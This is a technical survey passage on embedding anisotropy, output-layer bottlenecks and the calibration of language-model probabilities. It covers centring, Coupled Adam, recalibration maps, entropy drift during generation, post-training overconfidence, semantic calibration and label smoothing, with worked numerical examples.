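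Kulkarni and colleagues found that small batches and weak weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) both lowered the effective rank of the output matrix. They suggest that frequent tokens dominate small batches and push many rows in similar directions.

### Self-attention as a cause, and some exceptions

Anisotropy occurs even in models that have no rare tokens, so rare tokens cannot be its only cause. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* reports high cosine similarity between the internal representations of models that read and predict single characters or bytes. Average cosine similarity was also at least 0.2 in every layer of every speech model tested, but mostly close to 0 in convolutional image models.

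The proposed cause of anisotropy is self-attention, the step in which each position gathers information from others. A position compares its query vector with the key vectors of the other positions and gives more weight to those whose keys have a larger dot product with the query. In an untrained layer, adding a common vector to all the inputs concentrated these weights on fewer positions. During the training of BERT, the average query and the average key drifted along a shared line, in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last layers. Training may favour attention concentrated on a few positions, and the drift may be a way of producing that concentration.

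This evidence concerns vectors inside the network, whereas the Adam result concerns the rows of the output matrix, so both explanations can be true. But "inherent" is too strong, since one of the vision transformers in the same experiments had almost no anisotropy. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, and traced this to the final layer norm. A layer norm standardises each vector and then applies a learned scale and shift, so it can cancel a mean built up by earlier layers.

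### Two shifts that need not change a probability

Suppose we add the same vector *a* to every row of *W*. The logit of token *v* becomes

$$(w_v + a)\cdot h = w_v \cdot h + a \cdot h$$

The extra term is the same for every token, so it doesn't change the differences between logits or the probabilities in any context. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) sets *a* to minus the mean row. Subtracting the mean also leaves the loss and the standard deviation of the logits unchanged.

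In the breakfast model, the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a mean cosine of −0.15. Adding 10 to every entry turns them into (11, 10), (10, 11) and (10.5, 9), with a mean cosine of 0.996. For the hidden state (2, 1), this raises every logit by 30, from 2, 1 and 0 to 32, 31 and 30. The probabilities are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the log loss, the ECE and all other measures computed from them stay the same. We therefore can't infer anything about calibration from a high cosine similarity between the rows.

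Now add a vector *b* to every hidden state instead:

$$w_v \cdot (h + b) = w_v \cdot h + w_v \cdot b$$

A shared mean in the hidden states adds a bias to each logit that differs between tokens but is the same in every context. This could be a convenient way to store how common each token is overall. Subtracting the mean from a trained model's hidden states would change its probabilities unless the corresponding bias were added back to each logit.

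For example, the hidden states (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.80. Adding (5, 5) to both gives (7, 6) and (6, 7), with a similarity of 0.99. The shift raises the logits of "toast" and "eggs" by 5 and lowers the logit of "porridge" by 2.5. Adding biases of −5, −5 and 2.5 cancels these changes, so the probabilities stay the same for every hidden state.

These statements assume exact arithmetic and a free choice of weights, so they need two qualifications in practice. First, a large shared shift wastes numerical precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart, so a program that stored logits of 802, 801 and 800 in that format would round them all to 800. Second, some models rescale every hidden state to about the same length. If the mean cosine is 0.99, the part that varies between contexts has only about 10% of that length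 ($\sqrt{1 - 0.99}$), so the rows of *W* have to be longer to produce the same differences between logits.

A shift can also interfere with training. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, with and without centring the rows after every step. At the best learning rate, the losses were nearly the same. At high rates, the logits of the ordinary models grew out of control and training failed, while the centred models stayed stable. Centring reduced their measure of sensitivity to the learning rate from 0.31–0.51 to 0.03–0.06. Centring is therefore useful during training, but applying it to a trained model does not change the model's probabilities.

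### When anisotropy lowers the effective hidden size

Two output matrices can have identical cosine similarities but differ in which predictions they can produce. Suppose the first has the rows (−1, 5), (0, 5) and (1, 5), and the second has (−1, 5), (0, 6) and (1, 5). Only the length of the middle row differs, so every cosine is the same in both, with an average of 0.96.

Subtracting the mean row from the first matrix leaves rows that differ only in their first entry. The second column adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the probabilities, so the matrix is equivalent to the earlier model with a hidden size of 1 and cannot produce the distribution (0.45, 0.10, 0.45). The second matrix can produce it with the hidden state (0, −1.504). Each singular value that is zero after centring lowers the effective hidden size by 1, and the rank limit then applies with that smaller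 size.

Singular values that are small but not zero are harder to interpret, because the hidden states can compensate. If we divide one column of *W* by 1,000 and multiply the matching entry of every hidden state by 1,000, no logit changes. The effective rank of *W* may collapse, yet the model computes the same function. (Some neurons do use weak directions of *W* to control confidence.)

A better measurement therefore combines the rows with the hidden states:

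1. Run the model on a large sample of text and collect the hidden states. Subtract their mean from each one.
2. Subtract the mean row from every row of *W*.
3. Compute a QR decomposition of each of the two tables. Each gives a small *D* by *D* matrix *R*.
4. Compute the singular values of $R_h R_W^\top$, the product of the first small matrix and the transpose of the second.

These are the singular values of the full table of logits after removing both shifts, and they can be computed without building that table. A shared mean or a rescaling between *W* and the hidden states does not change them. If a few are large and the rest are negligible, the model really does use few directions on that text. However, they give unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones, so they cannot replace a direct test on the tokens of interest.

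The experiments of Kulkarni and colleagues are consistent with this. Their models with 28 million parameters and a log loss near 5 had effective ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Some of the smallest models, trained with little weight decay, predicted well despite a very low effective rank, but got much worse after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. These models may have relied on weak directions that rounding destroyed.

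Even a real loss of directions would not obviously explain overconfidence, since a more restricted output layer makes the best reachable predictions flatter.

### Whether forcing the vectors apart helped

Gao and colleagues added a penalty on the average cosine similarity between rows. They reported a perplexity 2.0 points lower on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, and gains of about one point in BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, that the penalty is not enough to prevent the problem. One possible reason, based on the cosine formula, is that the penalty reaches its minimum when the unit vectors average to zero, and two tight clusters on opposite sides of the origin can meet this condition while using a single direction.

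Later results were less encouraging. Ding and colleagues tried three methods for increasing isotropy: the cosine penalty, a method that forces the singular values to decay slowly, and a learned mapping to an evenly spread space. They measured accuracy, translation quality and summary quality. They call these adjustments to the embeddings "isotropy calibration", which is unrelated to calibration in the sense of matching probabilities to frequencies.

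On nine language-understanding tasks with three models, only two combinations of model, method and task gave a significant improvement. The cosine penalty had little effect. Controlling the singular values made the vectors more isotropic, raising the isotropy score in a translation model from 0.88 to 1.00, but BLEU fell from 26.15 to 22.94 for English to Romanian and from 22.81 to 16.27 for German to English. On some tasks the model gave the same answer every time. The researchers changed the geometry after all of these models had finished their original training, so the damage may come partly from disturbing weights that already worked together.

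Coupled Adam avoids that objection because it acts from the start of training. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk report these results, among others:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Isotropy score, Adam | Isotropy score, Coupled Adam | Test loss, Adam | Test loss, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.10 | 0.83 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.28 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
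| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.50 | 0.96 | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.51 | 0.86 | 2.257 | 2.273 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.40 | 0.82 | 2.278 | 2.277 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.34 | 0.65 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

The loss hardly changed even though the geometry changed a great deal. In the larger models, the loss was slightly worse with less data and almost identical with more, but each of those models was run only once in each setting. When a further experiment varied the step size for the embeddings in the smallest model, the isotropy score ranged from 0.97 to 0.01, yet the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. The mean row was never more than 6% as long as a typical row, so the score probably reflected the overall size of the vectors, as it does for the large cross.

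The embeddings became much better for comparing meanings. On standard word-similarity tests, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.05 to 0.57 in the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. Cosine similarity is measured from the origin, so adding the same vector to every embedding can badly distort it, even though the softmax output stays the same.

The same distinction helps to interpret two results that seem to favour isotropy. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributes dull and repetitive text to anisotropy and reports clear improvements from a new method. But the method changes both the training and the rule for choosing each token, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the geometry. In *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion* (2026), a translation model that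 outputs a vector instead of a softmax distribution collapsed completely unless the researchers froze the embeddings or added a penalty that spread them apart. The average cosine similarity reached 1 and the BLEU score stayed at zero. Such a model has a trivial solution, which is to give every word the same vector. A softmax trained with log loss does not, because identical rows would give every token the same probability and so increase the loss.

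### Confidence scores computed from embeddings

Anisotropy can affect uncertainty estimates directly when a confidence score is computed from the embedding vectors. For example, one can sample several answers to a question, embed each one, and treat high similarity between them as a sign of confidence. This takes less compute than using a second language model to group the answers by meaning, but it makes the score depend on where the origin is.

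Suppose each answer's embedding is the sum of a shared mean of length 3 and an individual part of length 1. If two unrelated answers have individual parts perpendicular to the mean and to each other, their cosine similarity is 9/10 = 0.9. Two identical answers have a similarity of 1. A program that counts any similarity above 0.8 as agreement would therefore count the model's unrelated answers as agreeing.

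Scores based on the eigenvalues of the similarity table have the same weakness. For ten unrelated answers with no shared mean, all ten eigenvalues are 1. Dividing them by ten and exponentiating the entropy of the resulting values gives 10, the number of distinct answers. With the shared mean, one eigenvalue is 9.1 and the other nine are 0.1, and the same calculation gives 1.65, so ten contradictory answers would look like strong confidence.

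*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) proposes recalibrating the similarity score without changing the embeddings. It fits an increasing function that maps cosine similarity to human ratings of how similar two sentences are. This avoids recomputing every stored embedding, which other remedies require. The output is a calibrated similarity rating, so estimating the probability that an answer is correct would require a second fit, on questions with known answers.

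A shared mean can change the order of similarity scores, and applying an increasing function to the scores cannot restore it. For example, the embedding (3, 1, 0), where the 3 is the shared part, has a cosine similarity of 0.965 with (3, 2, 0), which has the same individual direction, and 0.98 with (3, 0.8, 0.6), which has a different one. Subtracting the shared part changes the similarities to 1 and 0.8, which reverses their order. It therefore makes sense to estimate the mean from a large and varied sample, subtract it, and then recalibrate. Subtracting a mean estimated only from the answers to one question would remove what those answers have in common, including any real agreement.

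### The dominant direction as a warning signal

A direction shared by most vectors might also help to detect questions that a model cannot answer. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use it in one of three signals for deciding when a model should say "I don't know". The signals measure how much the feed-forward part of each layer contributes to the layer's output vector, how far it rotates the vector, and how well the change lines up with the dominant shared direction. Researchers often regard the feed-forward part as the main store of factual knowledge, so a weak or misaligned contribution suggests that the model is guessing rather than using stored knowledge.

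The signals adjust an uncertainty score, and the program answers only if the score is below a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold on *n* test questions, of which the model gets *c* right, so that it answers at least a share 1 − α of new questions. If the threshold also keeps at least a share 1 − β of the correct answers, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) \;\geq\; \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}} \cdot \frac{c}{n}$$

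With 1,000 questions, half of them answered correctly, and a threshold that lets the model answer 60%, keeping 80% of the correct answers gives a bound of 67%. Keeping 90% raises it to 75%. A better score improves the bound by ranking correct answers ahead of wrong ones. (The fraction *c*/*n* is an estimate of the model's accuracy, so the bound is only approximate when *n* is small.)

Across six sets of questions, the method averaged 75.0% correct on the questions answered, the highest of the methods compared. The method combines all three signals, so this average does not isolate the contribution of the anisotropic direction. It also measures how useful the score is for choosing which questions to answer, not how well calibrated the score is.

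## Testing whether the model's probabilities are calibrated

Calibration is a weaker requirement than correctness, so a calibrated model can still predict badly. Suppose two contexts are equally common. In one, token A comes next 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time, and in the other these figures are reversed. A model that always gives each token 50% is perfectly calibrated, because A does come next half the time when the model makes that prediction. Its log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.325 for the true probabilities.

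Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, divide the log loss in a way that separates the two requirements. Write *X* for the context, *Y* for the next token and *q* for the model's prediction. Let *c*(*q*) be the frequencies with which the tokens really occur, taken over all the contexts that receive exactly the prediction *q*. Then

$$\text{log loss} \;=\; H(Y \mid X) \;+\; I(Y; X \mid q) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(c(q)\,\|\,q\bigr)$$

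Here $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy of the true distributions, a loss no model can avoid. The term $I(Y; X \mid q)$ is missing information, which is the information the context holds about the next token beyond what the prediction captures. The KL term is the calibration error, the extra loss from using the prediction instead of the actual next-token frequencies across the contexts that receive it. The table applies this decomposition to three toy cases.

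| True probabilities (%) | Best or given prediction (%) | Log loss | Unavoidable | Missing information | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: 90-10 in half the contexts, 10-90 in the rest | 50-50 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Three tokens with fixed rows −1, 0 and 1: 45-10-45 in every context | 33-33-33 | 1.099 | 0.949 | 0 | 0.150 |
| King, woman, queen, man in an exact parallelogram: 40-40-10-10 in half the contexts, 10-10-40-40 in the rest | 25-25-25-25 | 1.386 | 1.194 | 0.193 | 0 |

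Even a hidden size of 1 can represent both distributions over two tokens, so the output layer doesn't cause the 50-50 prediction. It does cause the bad predictions in the other two cases. The model with fixed rows gives its middle token a probability of 33% when that token occurs 10% of the time, and a calibration test would detect this error. The test would miss the bad prediction forced by the parallelogram, because "king" does come next in 25% of the contexts that receive that prediction. Good calibration can therefore show that the bottleneck isn't making the probabilities untrustworthy, which is the complaint at issue, but it can't show that the bottleneck is harmless.

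A fully calibrated model's average entropy equals its log loss. The two are also equal for the model with fixed rows, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that a model is calibrated.

### Which errors training removes

The miscalibrated case depends on the rows staying fixed. Training could also learn a constant to add to each token's logit. The gradient for that constant is the token's average predicted probability minus the share of contexts in which the token occurs, so training adjusts the constant until the two are equal. In the example, a constant of −1.504 for the middle token gives 45%, 10% and 45%. A model without such constants can get the same effect from a mean that all its hidden states share.

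Matching the averages is not enough for calibration. A model could give "eggs" 10% in half of its contexts and 30% in the other half when the true probability is 20% in both. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that, for outcomes with two possible values, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its predictions lowers the expected loss, for log loss or any other strictly proper score.

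The proof takes two steps. If the predictor is calibrated, the outcome occurs 70% of the time when the prediction is 70%. A proper score makes 70% the best prediction for those cases, so changing it can't lower the loss. If the predictor is not calibrated, replacing each prediction with the outcome's actual frequency when that prediction is made lowers the loss. A calibrated predictor's loss may still be far from the lowest possible, because calibration only means that this kind of correction can't reduce it.

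Minimising log loss doesn't guarantee calibration, as Błasiok and colleagues show with an example of logistic regression. The outcomes 0 and 1 are equally common, and the input is a single number. It is drawn uniformly from between −3 and 1 when the outcome is 0, and from between −1 and 3 when the outcome is 1. Both outcomes are therefore equally likely for an input between −1 and 1, and the outcome is certain for any other input. Logistic regression can only multiply the input by a weight, add a constant and convert the result to a probability. Log loss is lowest with a weight of about 1.45 and a constant of 0, so the prediction rises from 19% at −1 to 81% at 1, although the outcome is 1 half the time throughout that range. Always predicting 50% would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher log loss.

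Logistic regression can be miscalibrated because it has no layer that could correct its predictions. A deep network usually has one. Błasiok and colleagues argue that if a simple correction could noticeably lower a large network's loss, training would probably have found it already, or the developers would have added a layer that let training find it. This argument is a heuristic, but they prove a formal version for squared loss. The proof assumes that training minimizes the loss plus λ times the network's complexity, and that a smooth correction adds at most one unit of complexity. Such corrections could then lower the loss by at most λ.

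They also bound how much miscalibration a small remaining gain can hide. Their measure, the smooth calibration error ε, needs no bins. It is the largest possible average of (outcome − prediction) × weight, where the weight is a function of the prediction that stays between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction does. For log loss in natural units,

$$2\varepsilon^2 \;\leq\; \text{largest loss reduction from a smooth correction}$$

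So if no smooth correction lowers the loss by more than 0.0002, ε is at most 0.01. Because of the square, a loss reduction that looks negligible can go with a calibration error of a percentage point or two.

All of this concerns the loss on new data, but training lowers the loss on the training data. Older image classifiers made many passes over small datasets during training and became overconfident on new images. A large language model sees most of its training text about once, so the two losses stay close. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers often watch only accuracy.

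Durai (2025) followed GPT-2 models through training with several random seeds in *Phases of Uncertainty*. The models started out cautious and fairly well calibrated, but later their confidence kept rising while their calibration got worse, especially on data unlike the training text. The hidden size and vocabulary size stayed constant, so neither can explain the change by itself.

### Fitting a correction on held-out text

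The theory leads directly to a test: try to correct the model's predictions without looking at the context, and see how far the log loss falls. The corrections are recalibration maps, functions that take in a predicted distribution and return another one. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on text that is newer than its training data, and save its full predictions along with the tokens that really occurred.
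2. Split the text by document, so that neighbouring tokens never land on both sides.
3. Fit a map on one side by minimising log loss. For a flexible map, set some of this side's documents aside to choose its settings, and allow "change nothing" as a choice.
4. Score the map on the other side, then exchange the sides and average the two results.

Apart from sampling noise, the achieved reduction cannot exceed the true calibration error, because the best map replaces each prediction *q* with *c*(*q*).

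Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran this test on 45 public checkpoints from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families, with 7 million to 73 billion parameters. The text was 96 documents from an August 2026 crawl of the web, or about 90,000 predictions per model. They used four maps. The simplest changes only the probability *p* of the top token, to

$$g(p) = \sigma\bigl(a\,\log\tfrac{p}{1-p} + b\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

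and scales all the other tokens up or down together to make room. Another is a single temperature. The vector map gives every token its own multiplier and offset for its log probability. The most flexible map is a small neural network that reads the whole predicted distribution and adds a correction to it.

These are some of the reductions in log loss, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text:

| Model | Temperature | Vector map | Small network |
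|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million | −0.001 | 2.192 | 1.975 |
| Pythia, 70 million | −0.014 | 3.614 | 1.828 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.263 | 0.784 | 0.570 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | −0.002 | 0.864 | 0.409 |
| Qwen2.5, 500 million | 0.080 | 0.233 | 0.198 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.023 | 0.124 | 0.116 |

The largest reduction was 3.614, for the 70-million-parameter Pythia, or about 0.33% of its log loss. The best map reduced the largest Qwen2.5 model's log loss by about 0.02%. The top-token map never reduced a model's log loss by more than 0.044%, and it made one model very slightly worse.

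The top-token ECE was also low, ranging from 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points across the ten Pythia models and from 0.6 to 1.3 points across the thirteen Qwen models. The smallest Pythia has a hidden size of 128 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which makes it about as narrow as published language models get. If a narrow output layer ruined top-token calibration, this model should have had a high ECE, but its ECE was at most 1.6 points.

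The bound on ε shows that these numbers are consistent with each other. The top-token map's largest reduction was 0.310 thousandths of a bit per byte, for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, or about 0.001 natural units per token. If no better correction existed, ε would be at most 2.2 percentage points.

### What the small reductions leave open

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues stress that the reductions are a lower bound on the calibration error and that small reductions don't rule out a large error, since a better correction may exist. For example, they first tried a larger correcting network on seven Pythia models. On four of them it overfitted and raised the loss on new text by 91 to 246 thousandths of a bit per byte, so the validation step left the predictions unchanged and the measured reduction was zero. The smaller, more heavily constrained network later found reductions of 0.4 to 1.8 thousandths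 of a bit per byte on those same four models.

The maps are also a poor way to detect errors caused by a narrow output layer. An output layer could reproduce any vector map with two more hidden dimensions, one holding the logarithm of the softmax denominator and the other a constant. The small network has 32 internal units, so 33 more dimensions would be enough to reproduce it. The test therefore covers only corrections that a slightly wider output layer could make. If the bottleneck spreads its errors over thousands of weak directions, these maps would miss most of them.

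A restricted output layer makes the best reachable predictions too flat, but adjusting the temperature improved none of the 45 models by more than about 0.06%. On average, the base models' predictions were therefore neither too flat nor too sharp. The vector map helped more, especially in small models, so the remaining errors have more to do with particular tokens than with the general level of confidence.

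Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained models that read single bytes. These models have only 256 possible outputs, so a flexible map can correct the whole distribution. Their hidden sizes range from below the vocabulary size to well above it. The widths in this table are implied by the researchers' parameter formula, and the reductions from a correcting network are averages over four amounts of training data.

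| Hidden size | Layers | Reduction, single models | Reduction, pooled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4 | 8.03 | 8.22 |
| 192 | 6 | 4.08 | 4.19 |
| 256 | 8 | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| 384 | 12 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 512 | 16 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 768 | 24 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The reduction shrinks most, proportionally, between widths 192 and 256, where the rank limit disappears. This is only weak evidence for the bottleneck, because the wider models are also deeper and much larger overall, and the reduction keeps shrinking after the limit is gone. Most of the 256 byte values rarely appear in English text, so a width of 192 probably wasn't much of a restriction.

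The pooled models are also evidence against the bottleneck explanation. Each pool averages the log probabilities of two or more separately trained models. Two models of width 128 together have up to 256 independent directions, enough to lift the rank limit, yet the pools needed as much correction as the single models. This isn't decisive, since models trained under the same restriction may share errors that averaging can't remove. Godey and Artzi's eight models, which differ only in the rank of the output matrix, would allow a cleaner test.

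### Entropy that rises over long generations

When a model is tested on human text, it predicts each token from human-written context. When it generates text, it continues its own output, and its calibration gets worse. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines a model as entropy calibrated if the average entropy of its predictions during generation equals its log loss on human text. The generated text becomes incoherent if the entropy is too high and repetitive if it is too low.

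The experiment used base models from four families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, and three datasets: Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. For each dataset, each model generated 5,000 continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. Before each continuation, the model received 128 tokens of human writing, placed after the prompt if there was one. On human text, the models' log loss stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. On the models' own text, the entropy per token started close to the log loss and then climbed.

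Larger models did little better on prose. The gap between entropy and log loss shrank as a power of model size, with an exponent of around −0.05 for the two prose datasets and around −0.3 for code. Halving the gap would take a model about ten times as large for code, but about a million times as large for prose. The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved somewhat faster with size, with exponents near −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. Cao and colleagues suspect this comes from changes in the training data.

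Their explanation is about rare tokens. A model has to give some probability to a great many tokens that it has almost never seen. Sooner or later it draws one, and then it has to continue from a context that is unlike its training text, which makes it less certain and more likely to draw another odd token. In a simplified version, the model goes off track as soon as it writes a token that it saw exactly once in training. If the *i*th most common token has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ and the model trains on *m* tokens, the chance of this at each step is proportional to

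$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

The code dataset has an α of 1.5, so a thousand times as much data makes the accident ten times rarer. The stories have an α of 1.114, so the same increase only halves the chance. The formula predicts exponents of −0.33 for code, −0.10 for stories and +0.09 for Wikipedia, all fairly close to the measured ones. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are not many. Also, a real model can recover from an odd word, while the simplified one cannot.

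The output layer can't be the main cause of the rise, because it is the same at token 1,000 as at token 1, where the entropy was about right. If width were the obstacle, large models should also have shown a smaller rise than small ones, since their hidden states are generally much wider. The bottleneck could still help start the rise if it pushes a little extra probability onto unlikely tokens, because the model would then be more likely to sample a first one. Testing Godey and Artzi's models could show whether the rise starts sooner with narrower layers.

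The usual remedies lowered the entropy but raised the log loss on human text, so the models covered less of what people write. Lowering the temperature to between 0.8 and 0.95 had both effects, and so did instruction tuning, which also left the largest models with too little entropy instead of too much.

Cao and colleagues prove that this price is avoidable in principle. Their method lowers the probability of a token according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be after it:

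$$p'(\text{token}) \;\propto\; \exp\bigl\{(1+\alpha_t)\log p(\text{token}) - \alpha_t \times \text{future entropy after the token}\bigr\}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a fitted weight for step $t$, unrelated to the $\alpha$ used for word frequencies. If another model can predict the future entropy accurately, the adjusted model is almost entropy calibrated and its log loss is no higher than before. The procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, so nobody can use it in its current form.

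### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the probabilities that the base model gave to the letters A to D closely matched how often those answers were correct. The match was much worse after post-training, and the ECE rose from 0.7% to 7.4%.

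Recent open models show the same pattern. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured ECEs on MMLU of 10.8% for the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, 16.7% for Qwen2.5-14B and 23.8% for Gemma-3-27B. Fitting a single temperature on questions with known answers reduced the error to 1.5% for Llama and 2.3% for Qwen. Their method, which chooses a temperature without known answers, mainly by using the base model as a guide, reduced the errors to 2.9%, 2.4% and 5.2%, respectively.

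A rank limit is very unlikely to have caused these errors. The test compares only four letters, and a hidden size of 3 is enough to give four tokens any probabilities, unless their rows in the output matrix are affinely dependent. Post-training can change the numbers in that matrix, but it leaves the hidden size and vocabulary essentially unchanged, so the limit is the same before and after. A single temperature couldn't have repaired a rank limit, because it only rescales the logits.

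Luo and colleagues also applied the output matrix to the hidden state of every layer to find where the two versions diverge. When the base and post-trained Llama models gave the same answer, their predictions stayed similar through most layers, but the post-trained model ended up more confident. When they gave different answers, their predictions split sharply at one intermediate layer, so at least for those questions, the change happened well before the output layer.

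Reinforcement learning has an obvious reason to damage calibration. Suppose that, among questions a model can't tell apart, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right otherwise. If the model gives A with probability *q* and earns a reward of 1 for each right answer, its average reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

Suppose one of two answers is right with probability 0.7, the model gives it with probability *q*, and a right answer scores one point. The expected reward is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 1, where it is 0.70. At the calibrated value, *q* = 0.7, it is only 0.58. Log loss would be lowest at exactly 0.7. A reward for right answers is not a proper scoring rule, so the argument for calibrated base models doesn't apply to it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a similar incentive in benchmarks, because most score "I don't know" as zero, the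 same as a wrong answer.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured the effect while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common method that rewards a model for the better answers in a group of its own attempts. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally confident in all its answers. On competition problems, the paper's measure of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Most of that error was present at the start because Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training.

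According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own output than when the user supplies the same answer. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the context.

### Calibration over meanings

Tests on multiple-choice letters and single tokens don't cover most uses of language models, so Nakkiran and colleagues tested semantic calibration. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. The questions came from two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. The researchers ran over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, which answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out their reasoning.

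Base models were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Model size made no clear difference. The good calibration is surprising because nothing in next-token training refers to the meaning of an answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by extending the argument about corrections. Suppose a base model gives its favourite answer 70% of the time on certain questions and is right on only 60% of them. Shifting the probability of that answer from 70% to 60% would lower the log loss by 0.023 per question. But the model writes token by token, so it has to spread this shift over its choices. If *g* is the probability that the answer will turn out to be the favourite one once a certain token is in place, the model has to multiply that token's probability by

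$$1 - g + 0.643\,g$$

and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. (The factor 0.643 is the ratio of the new odds, 60 to 40, to the old odds, 70 to 30.) If the favourite answer is Paris, the opening token "Paris" has a *g* of 1 and gets the factor 0.643. "Rome" has a *g* of 0 and gets 1. "It's" leaves the answer open, with a *g* of 0.7, and gets 0.75, which the rescaling turns back into exactly 1.

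The adjustment is therefore simple if the network can work out *g*, which means predicting its own answer before writing it. Training should then find the adjustment and leave the model calibrated. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for several Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on did well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. Parts of the argument remain unproved, and it applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail, for example, on questions built around popular misconceptions.

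Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. The cleanest comparison uses three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned to imitate example answers, and one that then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the answers that raters preferred. The imitation version, trained with log loss, remained fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. All three have the same architecture and hidden size, so the difference must come from training. However, Huang, Lu and Zeng found that instruction tuning also worsened calibration in a range of open models.

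This evidence doesn't fully test the bottleneck's effects, because semantic confidence covers only the most common answer, and the bottleneck is more likely to distort how probability is split among several plausible answers. A more direct test would check whether answers that a base model gives 20% of the time are right 20% of the time, including its second and third most common answers.

Written reasoning also made base models miscalibrated, but in the opposite direction, leaving them underconfident. On grade-school mathematics, their most common final answer was almost always right, but it led the other answers by only a modest margin. The explanation in terms of *g* predicts miscalibration here, because a model that needs to reason can't predict its conclusion in advance. The same base models, with the same output layer, were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately.

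The effect of reasoning on calibration depends on how confidence is measured. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, in sixteen combinations of model and dataset. Reasoning made confidence from token probabilities less calibrated in most of them, and in one case the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Confidence from agreement between sampled answers became better calibrated in all sixteen, though the remaining error could still be large. For Gemma3-4B on a set of visual mathematics problems, reasoning cut the ECE of agreement from 0.521 to 0.268 and raised that of the token probabilities from 0.397 to 0.513.

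## Finding what sets the model's level of confidence

Post-training can ruin a model's calibration without changing its hidden size or vocabulary size, so something else must also affect its confidence. Huang and colleagues argue that the two sizes still matter. In their account, a small model with a large vocabulary cannot easily become overconfident, which is why a standard remedy for overconfidence does little for such models.

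### Label smoothing

The remedy is label smoothing, which changes the training target. Log loss treats the token that occurred as 100% right and every other token as 0% right. Label smoothing takes a share β of this target and divides it equally among all *V* tokens. If *y* is the token that occurred, the loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = (1-\beta)\,(-\log p_y) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{V}\sum_v (-\log p_v)$$

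With β = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 128,256, the target is 90% for the token that occurred and about 0.00008% for each other token. On a single training example, ordinary log loss keeps falling as the gap between the right token's logit and the others grows, but the smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of about 14 and rises beyond it.

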